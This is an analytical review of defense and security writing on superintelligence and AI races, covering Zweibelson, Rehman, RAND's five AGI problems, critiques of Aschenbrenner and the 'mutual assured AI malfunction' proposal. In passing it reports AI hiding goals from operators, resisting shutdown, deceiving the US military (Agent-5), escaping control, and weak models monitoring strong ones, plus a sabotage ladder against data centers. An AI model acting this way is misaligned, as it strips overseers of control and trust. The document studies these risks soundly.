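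### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. It then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional the month before.

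In March 2026, Scharre (2026) attributed the slow adoption of AI to bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change, and called it a fallacy to blame ethical worries. He credited the Pentagon's leaders with being willing to disrupt the bureaucracy. The dispute only partly fits his account. It began over limits on use, which are an ethical matter, but the Pentagon's own designation now threatens to keep a leading model out of its systems. A better model would not have resolved the dispute.

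The direct harm to the military is probably modest, because OpenAI's best model scores about the same as Anthropic's on Epoch's index. Replacing one with the other would take months of integration and testing, without much loss of capability. But if a single company had superintelligence and its nearest competitor were a year behind, the United States would lead the world in AI while its armed forces had no access to the system that put it ahead. Aschenbrenner expects the government to prevent this by taking charge of AGI development, which would replace a dispute over a contract with a much larger one over control of the company.

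## Military and defense writers who expect superintelligence to transform war

Fearon, Scharre and Lindsay expect nuclear weapons, slow institutions and the need for human judgment to limit what AI can do in war. Other defense writers doubt that these limits will hold. Ben Zweibelson, a combat veteran who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, goes furthest. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he tells officers and officials that AGI should arrive within a decade and will make virtually everything they know about modern warfare irrelevant. Marine Corps University Press published the article, but he does not speak for the armed forces.

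He defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, which most writers would call superintelligence. Later he says that getting from AGI to superintelligence might take up to a year, so he also uses "AGI" for an earlier stage.

Most of the other defense writers who take superintelligence seriously are less certain. They treat a sudden military upheaval as something to prepare for, and several decline to say when it might come.

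### Boomers, doomers and groomers

Zweibelson sorts opinion about AI into three camps. "Boomers" think progress will hit a limit, such as a shortage of training data, and that AI will remain a tool under human control. "Doomers" expect AGI to destroy or enslave humanity, or an authoritarian government to get it first and use it against everyone else. "Groomers" think nobody can stop AGI, but that with careful preparation it could bring enormous prosperity. He acknowledges that there are other views and that some people, such as Elon Musk, belong to two camps.

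Lindsay would be a boomer in Zweibelson's classification, but Scharre and Fearon don't fit any of its camps. Scharre thinks AGI could arrive within about ten years but still expects armies to need decades to change. Fearon allows for superintelligence but still expects nuclear retaliation to work. They don't fit because Zweibelson classifies people by what they think AI will become and assumes that the military consequences follow. Much of the dispute over the two forecasts is about whether that assumption is right.

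His own position combines two of the camps. He shares the doomers' fear that AGI could turn on its makers, but he also wants what he calls the Free World to win the race to build it. He admits that the winner might be destroyed anyway.

### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Zweibelson argues that AGI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it might adopt new goals and hide them from its operators. A nuclear weapon does what its designers built it to do, and it kills millions only if a person decides to use it. This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* describes a related problem for deterrence, which assumes an adversary that can perceive risks and respond to threats. An AI acting on its own might do neither.

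He also argues that nobody could defend against AGI without having it. The first country to get it might immediately gain an advantage that no nuclear arsenal could deter, so a rival might consider a nuclear strike just before that happened. He points out that Aschenbrenner's strategy doesn't include this option. But he doesn't explain how AGI would stop missiles already hidden at sea, the main question Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani address.

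Instead he borrows a comparison from Aschenbrenner, who likens the step from AI to AGI to the step from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs. The history of the hydrogen bomb doesn't support the idea of a decisive lead. The United States tested one in 1952, about three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable design, but that lead did not enable it to disarm the Soviet Union.

The defense analyst Iskander Rehman is more careful about the nuclear comparison. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, which he researched while at RAND and wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman (2025) finds the comparison useful mainly as a guide to how much strategists may have to rethink. Bernard Brodie concluded in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them, and superintelligence might force an equally large change. Rehman also thinks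 nuclear deterrence theory contains the deepest work in strategic studies on mutual vulnerability, escalation and the spread of dangerous technology.

He finds the comparison misleading in several ways. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. Nobody will have a comparable way to detect superintelligence, so governments may not know when a rival has it and may take a while to recognize their own.

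The confusion Rehman expects would be a problem for both forecasts. In AI 2027, officials know the American lead almost to the month, and Aschenbrenner's plan for a settlement requires China to see that it has lost. In late 2026, people argued over whether AGI had already arrived, even though anyone could try the models in question, which suggests that Rehman is right.

The bomb's effects were also immediate and visible to everyone, whereas general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. Governments built the bomb in secret, but private companies lead in AI and some publish their models. Controlling a superintelligence means controlling not only people, as with nuclear weapons, but also a system that might outwit them.

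Rehman concludes that AI will probably "accelerate and distort" nuclear deterrence without ending it. He expects AI to help with hiding as well as searching, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's signature. Any decisive lead might be brief and hard to measure at the time.

Rehman also warns of a danger that the defenders of deterrence have mostly overlooked. Several of them recommend feeding false data to an enemy's AI. He suggests that a constant stream of corrupted data might also damage whatever keeps that AI obedient, so a country protecting its submarines could accidentally help release a system that nobody controls. He offers no case in which this has happened, but the risk gives rivals a reason to agree to ban some forms of interference with each other's nuclear systems.

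### Phantasmal war

Zweibelson expects AGI to produce what he calls phantasmal war, in which an attacker destroys a society's shared sense of what is real. An AGI could launch untraceable cyberattacks, crash financial markets, flood social media with convincing fakes and paralyze infrastructure, all at once. People might no longer be able to tell what was happening, or that there was a war. He says no army would need to lose a battle, because soldiers would never leave their barracks.

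He illustrates this with invented stories. In one, China moves against Taiwan in June 2030, and almost overnight 80 percent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. The rest are mostly people who don't use certain social media or have little access to computers. In another, American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other within hours and leave humanity with seventeenth-century technology.

Parts of this are plausible, since governments already use cyberattacks and false stories. But changing the minds of most of a country overnight goes much further than confusing people, and the article gives no mechanism for it beyond the attacker's intelligence. Confusion at home also wouldn't stop a submarine crew from retaliating. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to persuade the leaders to surrender or the officers to disobey, which amounts to the mind control that Fearon allows as his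 one exception.

The closest parallel in the two forecasts is Agent-5's deception of the US military in AI 2027. This deception requires much less than changing a whole population's mind, because Agent-5 already advises the people it deceives.

The idea is also very hard to test. Zweibelson says the losing side might never realize it had fought a war, so even a long peace wouldn't be evidence against the claim. Officers can reasonably plan for fake orders or a failing power grid because they can run exercises and see what breaks, but it is less clear what they could do about a defeat nobody can notice.

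### Whether military theory has to change

According to Zweibelson, Western doctrine still follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as a political activity, decided by defeating the enemy's army and breaking the enemy society's will to resist. He thinks AGI would have no reason to fight that way. Of the older theorists, he thinks only Sun Tzu, who held that all warfare is deception, leaves enough room for phantasmal war.

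Zweibelson proposes a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war instead. Eschatology is belief about the end of the world, and the term comes from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who described a view of history as heading toward one last battle. In Zweibelson's version, that battle comes with AGI, and war then ends because AGI has either settled the quarrels that cause it or wiped out humanity.

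But Zweibelson's Taiwan story fits the older theory quite well. China has a political aim, breaks Taiwan's will to resist and gets the island, which Clausewitz would have recognized as a victory. Zweibelson partly concedes the point, saying that conventional thinking may be adequate while people race each other to AGI. His case is stronger for a conflict with an AGI that has its own goals, because a government might have nothing to offer it or threaten it with.

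His advice is also more conventional than his philosophy, and a reader who rejected techno-eschatology could accept nearly all of it. He recommends export controls on chips, sanctions, better security at AI companies, keeping critical infrastructure on American territory, and perhaps an agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He repeats Aschenbrenner's idea of using weaker but trusted AI models to monitor stronger ones. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a lead of three to six months over China may be too short, and that one or two years would leave time to reduce the risks.

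### Machines in place of commanders

Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, make a narrower claim with better evidence. They argue (2025) that AI may come to make better decisions in war than experienced commanders, and that the United States should stop assuming otherwise when deciding what research to fund.

Their evidence comes from psychology. Paul Meehl found that statistical formulas, often very crude ones, predicted outcomes as well as or better than clinicians and other professionals. Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters often make good decisions within moments. Daniel Kahneman explained the difference by saying that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings are predictable, they can practice repeatedly, and they quickly learn whether they were right. War rarely meets any of these conditions, so commanders' intuition is likely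 to be least reliable in confusing situations, which is when people most want to use it.

An AI would have to learn about war under the same bad conditions. Gerras and Hill answer that newer systems need fewer examples, and that an AI can survive a mistake that would kill an officer. The first point has held up well, but surviving a mistake helps only if somebody can later identify the mistaken decision.

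Gerras and Hill's argument also overlaps less with Lindsay's than it first appears. Meehl's experiments tested prediction, which Lindsay agrees machines will get better at. Gerras and Hill weaken the case for keeping people in charge because of their instincts, but not the case for having people decide what a war is for.

### Wonder weapons and how to plan for them

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five national security problems that AGI might cause. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee the following month:

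- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon.
- **Systemic shifts.** It might change the balance of power more broadly, to the benefit of countries that are good at adopting it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** It might teach people without training to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** It might act independently and resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** The race to build it might start a war, even if countries are wrong about what it can do.

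Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, rejects two of the five, and his argument about retaliation bears most directly on wonder weapons.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is more modest than Aschenbrenner's. Mitre describes a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with its own cyberattack, though its nuclear weapons might still work. He says such an advantage could upset the balance in key regions, which is much less than the ability to defeat any rival.

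Rehman sets a higher bar for a first-mover advantage, which he says is possible if superintelligence produces a weapon that can get past cyber defenses, disable an enemy's command systems and outperform anything the enemy has. A great leap in science or industrial output could also shift power toward the country that made it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its uses were both visible and built into military forces. A cyber weapon might work while secret, but it would have to be visible to make a rival back down.

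Later writers sometimes drop the word "might". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the RAND paper alongside *Situational Awareness* for examples of what could give a country a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner predicts that advantage, but Mitre told the senators that the pace of AGI's emergence was "uncertain and hotly debated".

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, think that uncertainty about whether AI will match or exceed human abilities is a reason to prepare. They call such AI a "technically credible possibility" and say that planning as if it will not arrive would leave the country with no ideas if it did. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that leaders seldom choose their crises, as George W. Bush found on September 11. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, recommends that governments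 prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

This reasoning works for cheap precautions. Suppose a wonder weapon has a 5 percent chance of appearing, and a contingency plan would reduce the resulting damage by 100 units. The plan is worth making if it costs less than 5 units, so even someone who thinks the forecasts are probably wrong should want it. If the chance were 1 percent, the plan would have to cost less than 1 unit.

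Mitre mostly recommends measures of this kind. He wants officials to understand the technology, experiment with it, and have plans ready in case an AI escapes control or China gets ahead. He also wants the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon. This search is cheap but could alarm a rival that heard about it. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later briefing, he warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. The argument from uncertainty gives much less support to steps that could themselves start a war, such as sabotaging a rival's AI projects, because they could do far more harm.

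It may also be a mistake to start from a list of problems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that a government that handles threats separately could wrongly believe it is safe once it has dealt with each one, even though AI is changing the pace of the science behind all of them. But an office writing a plan needs something specific to plan for, and the five problems at least provide that.

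### What security leaders told OpenAI

OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures, and Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) draw on these interviews in *AI and International Security*. They don't say how many people were interviewed, but they thank 18 by name for speaking with them, including former national security advisor H. R. McMaster, two former deputy national security advisors, the directors of Los Alamos National Laboratory and RAND, and OpenAI's own chief economist.

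The interviewees were far less sure than Zweibelson, and none expressed confidence in predicting the future of AI and security or claimed to know the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Many of the interviewees' concerns were near-term, including cyberattacks, biological threats, faster decisions in a crisis, and leaders finding it politically easier to go to war.

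These writers often described adopting AI as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut, which is close to Scharre's view. Danzig makes much the same point in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, where he urges the government to assimilate the AI it already has without waiting for an uncertain future.

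OpenAI sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in the paper's conclusion that governments need more experience with AI and more help from the companies that make it. The paper also proposes a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. This would make OpenAI's main product an indicator of national strength. The paper quotes only five of the interviewees by name, so readers have to trust its summary of what the others said. But it also reports that nobody knows what AI will do, which a company would be unlikely to include in a sales pitch.

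Pruet and colleagues say both forecasts examine how even a small lead could become decisive. They don't endorse the claim, but they suggest one way it could come true. A general who can see only five moves ahead will choose a supply route that looks best for those five moves but turns into a trap on the sixth. If one country's AI can reliably plan a single move further than its rival's, it could set traps like this that the rival would keep falling into. A gradual improvement in AI would then produce a sudden change in who wins.

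This is a more specific mechanism than anything Zweibelson offers. Its weakness is that war is less predictable than a board game. If a planner is right about each move 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about six in a row only 53 percent of the time. The paper's definition of how far a system can plan accounts for such errors, but in war they might keep even the best planner from planning far ahead.

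### Where their dates come from

None of these writers works out an arrival date from evidence of their own.

| Writer | Date for AGI or superintelligence | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Zweibelson | 2027–30, or possibly a decade or two later | Mostly AI developers and futurists, with some test scores |
| Rehman | None | Says predictions change almost monthly |
| Gerras and Hill | None | Their research on decisions concerns ability, not timing |
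| Mitre | "The next few years", as a hypothetical | Argues only that AGI is plausible |
| Pruet and colleagues | None; they say much of the debate is now between two years and ten | Trends in AI and the state of expert debate |

Of these writers, Zweibelson relies most on the AI industry. Of his 108 endnotes, 14 cite *Situational Awareness*, and he never mentions AI 2027. He takes from Aschenbrenner the claim that superintelligence will soon follow AGI, the estimate of how large a lead would matter, and the expectation that today's forces will need to be replaced entirely. For dates he also cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which said that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Amodei's agreement adds less support than a second source normally would, because he and Aschenbrenner come from the same small industry and rely on similar trends.

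His own evidence is a thought experiment and rising test scores, including 44.4 percent on a very hard exam for AI models. He argues that once an AI can write one doctoral dissertation as good as a person's, a thousand copies could write a thousand in a month and use the results to improve themselves. This explains why progress might speed up, but not when. A thousand copies of one model may also have much the same ideas.

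Advances during 2026 have made Zweibelson's dates look more plausible than his own evidence did. In his opening story, OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026. Greg Brockman did declare in September that AGI had arrived, although the model was not the superhuman intellect of the story. But Zweibelson's caveat is very large, since a two-decade delay would move his window to 2047–50, within the range that Kreps assumes. A reader could therefore accept his article and still reject everything AI 2027 and Situational Awareness say about this decade.

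RAND has looked at timing more directly, and its researchers disagree. AEI, a think tank, describes a 2025 RAND report that doubted larger language models would lead to AGI, partly because they seemed to memorize instead of reasoning. That objection has held up as poorly as Kannegieter's. RAND Europe (2025) used trends in AI capabilities and expert forecasts to examine how soon AGI might emerge, an independent check that Zweibelson's article lacks. Predd and Geist co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues 2026), which tries to turn a polarized argument into concrete strategies.

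Pruet and colleagues suggest that the exact date no longer matters much for deciding whether to act, because both two years and ten are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. That is true of a submarine program, which takes more than ten years, but not of emergency measures such as taking over AI companies, which a government might accept if it thought it had two years left and regret if it turned out to have ten. Ten years would also give a nuclear power time for many of the countermeasures that Fearon and Winter-Levy describe.

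## Security scholars on the danger of acting on the forecasts

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner advises the United States to race to superintelligence and win. Several security scholars think following this advice could be as dangerous as the weapons he predicts, and some of them accept his military forecast for the sake of argument. Their objection applies less to *AI 2027*, which recommends neither of its two endings.

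### National survival and human survival

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitization theory, which explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. Someone with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a nation or some other group. If the right audience agrees, measures that would normally be out of the question become acceptable. Lindsay suspects that people exaggerate the threat from AGI for profit, but governments can securitize a real threat too.

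The month after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Deogin (2024), who writes under a posting name, applied this theory to it in *Against Aschenbrenner*. Deogin gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five people there, many would expect it to bomb the launch site. The number of deaths therefore doesn't decide what counts as a matter of security.

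The essay relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten threats to humanity as a whole, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. He found two ways of describing such threats, either as a danger to all of humanity that requires mutual restraint or as a danger that a rival nation will get ahead. When the second description prevailed, the great powers generally failed to deal with the threat.

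Deogin puts Aschenbrenner firmly in the national camp. Aschenbrenner's essays use "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Word counts are crude evidence, but his stated views are better evidence. He worries most about a rival stealing an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, and he dismisses a pause in development as "clearly not the way". His reasoning also looks circular. He rejects a pause because of the contest with China, and he treats the contest as unavoidable partly because he has ruled out a pause.

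Sears's cases support a weaker conclusion than Deogin draws from them. Sears defines failure partly as a response too weak to reduce the danger, so it is partly true by definition that failure leaves people in danger. Describing the threat in national terms may also be a symptom of rivalry rather than a cause of failure. Washington and Moscow were already becoming rivals in 1946, which could explain both how they talked about atomic energy and why neither would give up the bomb. And Sears's partial successes, such as the ozone hole and nuclear nonproliferation, required the great powers to sacrifice little of their own military strength. Responding to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner describes it, would require them to sacrifice far more.

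Deogin's one good answer to this is that nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give anything up, and neither can be sure of winning. By contrast, the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union wouldn't forgo its own until the Americans gave theirs up.

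### Whether the forecast helps to create the race

Aschenbrenner calls his prediction of a government AGI project descriptive, but Deogin calls it performative, meaning that Aschenbrenner would help start a race by persuading officials that one is coming. Part of Deogin's argument is that if AGI costs so much that only a government fearing for its survival would pay for it, AGI will come much later without that fear.

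This part has not held up well, because companies have been willing to pay. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues described several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, and AI has kept improving quickly without a government project.

The political effect is harder to judge. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* was published, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The timing fits Deogin's claim but doesn't prove it. Sears had found governments treating AI as a means to national supremacy before Aschenbrenner published the essay.

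In their October 2026 paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which discusses Aschenbrenner by name, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung looked for signs of an AI race. They found plenty of American talk about one, such as President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins. But his government had repeatedly loosened chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. The three scholars saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. China did not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, though they fear it would start if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

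Talk of an AI race has spread further than the policy of racing. China's public behavior is limited evidence of whether its government takes Aschenbrenner seriously, because a government that did would have good reason to keep quiet. It would, however, find the data centers hard to hide.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take a different approach. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. They quote Aschenbrenner's claim of "complete dominance" and don't dispute it. They ask what else would follow if it were true:

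1. Superintelligence gives the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and would have reason to attack it before it was finished.
4. The advantage would have to come suddenly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or step in. AI would have to improve extremely fast, which is when its developers would find it hardest to control.
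5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country.
6. A government that accepts the first two premises should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but outsiders could track its buildings, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety. Spying poses a similar problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

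A fourth possibility is that a rival that puts survival first would accept American dominance rather than attack a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two authors reply that such a rival might risk a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional missiles, and hope the war does not escalate.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a country would start a preventive war over AI. They argue that officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not end the other side's program, and that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think a government could take that risk if it saw that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This seems right, and it makes the second premise the weakest. Governments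 may know much less than the argument requires, which would make a preventive war less likely and a careless race more likely.

The step about control is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to attack. A system with a decisive advantage would have to be able to beat every rival AI and every army, including the army of the country that built it. Methods that kept one system obedient might fail soon afterwards on a far more capable one. How likely a loss of control is remains uncertain, because AI might also speed up research on control, as Aschenbrenner is counting on it to do.

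In their fifth step, Katzke and Futerman argue that Aschenbrenner's plan could endanger the democracy it is meant to protect. He wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, but the company, official or agency in charge of one could carry out a coup much more easily than anyone can today. They compare a safe system to a soldier who refuses illegal orders, and doubt that a hurried, secret project would leave enough time and openness to build one.

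### How much trust restraint would need

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other won't. A race would be harder to avoid in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In their illustration, on the reading that matches their text, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10*p* and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one-ninth. Each of the other rows in the table changes one number.

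| Assumption | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Winning alone is more attractive | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Losing is much worse | 10 | 2 | 1 | −20 | 72% |
| Winning alone is best of all | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |

Based on the first row, the two authors think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But they score being at a rival's mercy, which they elsewhere call a worst-case scenario for a state, as only one point worse than a race between equals.

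Another of their examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which Washington considers just as bad as losing control. The United States would then go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The argument for a trust dilemma may be correct, but a government that fears defeat as much as extinction would need very good inspections to be that sure.

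Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes shared dangers, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals.

Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could provide enough confidence that an AI agreement was being followed. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centers. They base this partly on earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study when arms control succeeds. But in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe themselves place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its military and civilian uses look alike and are so entangled that an inspector who saw enough to check compliance would also see military and commercial secrets.

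Vaynman and Volpe's view is more convincing because the companies that aim at superintelligence also sell everyday AI services, so the size of a data center doesn't reveal its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe would settle for an agreement among leading states and companies to make military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. That wouldn't stop a race to superintelligence, but they worry less about one because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for the leader to reshape the international order. This broadly contradicts Aschenbrenner's view of leads.

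### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote a 2006 RAND study of preventive attack, thinks the chances of war depend more on what leaders believe about AI's capabilities and progress than on the reality. His chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues names neither forecast. He defines AGI as AI that can improve itself and does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people. He doesn't expect it before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to absorb it.

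Therefore, even if Fearon is right that no AI will make a disarming strike safe, a government that expected a rival to build such an AI could still start a war to prevent it. Conversely, a real breakthrough would not provoke an attack if nobody believed in it.

Mueller points out that fear alone doesn't start a war, because leaders must also think attacking will leave them better off. China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster. He describes three ways to dissuade governments tempted to attack.

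A country can protect its AI projects by hiding them, hardening them or spreading the work over many sites, and it can also attack the enemy's weapons first. Protection costs a great deal in advance, and the attacker will look for whatever weak point remains. A low chance of success doesn't deter an attacker if trying is cheap. If disabling a project is worth 100 units and a cyberattack costs 1, the attack is worth trying when its chance of success is just over 1 percent, unless the attacker also fears retaliation.

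The second way is to threaten retaliation. This should work against missile strikes on American data centers, because everyone would know who had fired. It works less well against sabotage that resembles a software fault, or against an attack too small to justify a war. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough either, since a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its projects to destroy the leader's.

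The third way is to make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about AI projects. Mueller says Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders might feel much the same if they expected to lose the race decisively. But reputations change slowly, so reassurance takes time, and racing hard undermines it.

These methods partly conflict, because a country can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller prefers measures that cause little conflict, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks. Frelinger and Mueller later built their rideout strategy around this kind of resilience, drawing on what had steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

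Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. By this standard, *Situational Awareness* does harm even if its claims are accurate. Officials would need to hear accurate claims, but a public argument that persuades Washington will also reach Beijing. Mueller admits that governments have little control over such claims, because companies can attract investors by making them.

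### Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead

Aschenbrenner's best answer to these critics is that racing makes caution possible because, he writes, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". With a lead of one or two years, rather than a month or two, the United States could take an extra six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, or direct them toward defenses against new weapons. If it held back and China didn't, it would have no lead to use in these ways.

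Aschenbrenner's critics can't easily dismiss this argument, because they also consider a close race the most dangerous kind. Rendall and colleagues say the plan could fail in three ways. First, at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Second, the race might start a war, since Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States finish and then accept its terms, or that the United States could disarm China with acceptable losses. Third, people might lose control of AI, because a race takes time and money away from safety and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

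They also question whether Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. A country with a comfortable lead may also not know that it has one, or may not want to give it up. Deogin adds that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb project had failed, and that during the Cold War American officials feared a missile gap that didn't exist.

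One argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* partly supports Aschenbrenner. When several developers can each release a dangerous system, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging such a system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If one developer were so far ahead that nobody else could build the system yet, the chance would be 10 percent.

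The evidence on how likely people are to lose control of AI is thin. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey records only opinions, and an AI that sought power might fail to gain it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, share Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence could bring complete dominance, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close, because no nuclear power would accept such an outcome. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

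They describe an escalation ladder. A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly tamper with training data or chips, openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power, fire missiles at the data center, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps a saboteur avoid detection.

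In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would see it, rivals could strike it before it was finished, and a large fraction of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Their argument addresses the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's. They also reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and they expect governments to break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

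To keep the standoff stable, governments would leave their data centers open to attack, build them far from cities, and agree on what each step of escalation means. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. Once tensions had eased, several countries would supervise slow, low-risk development of superintelligence and share the benefits. The proposal is also a counterexample to Deogin's argument, since its three authors insist on viewing AI as a matter of national security and still argue for restraint.

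One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a country retaliates after a nuclear attack everyone can see, but to sabotage a bid for superintelligence it would have to detect a research breakthrough inside a guarded building and act in time. It might also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections to help with these problems, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a facility is following the rules.

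Secrecy is another problem, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck has no reason to be deterred next time. It could also mistake bad luck for sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage, and in *AI 2027* they only slow the Chinese project. If cyberattacks failed, the next step would be firing missiles at a nuclear power. If Fearon is right about retaliation, the attacker would be risking that war to prevent a dominance that was never possible.

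### What shorter timelines change

A "short timeline" can mean that superintelligence arrives soon or that the intelligence explosion ends quickly once it begins. The two meanings affect the arguments differently.

An early arrival makes Aschenbrenner's advice more urgent but his plan harder to carry out. Pimpale estimates that the American lead is about seven months. If so, six months of extra safety work would use up nearly all of it, and a year or two would leave the United States little time to widen it. More time might allow a larger lead, though China would also have that time.

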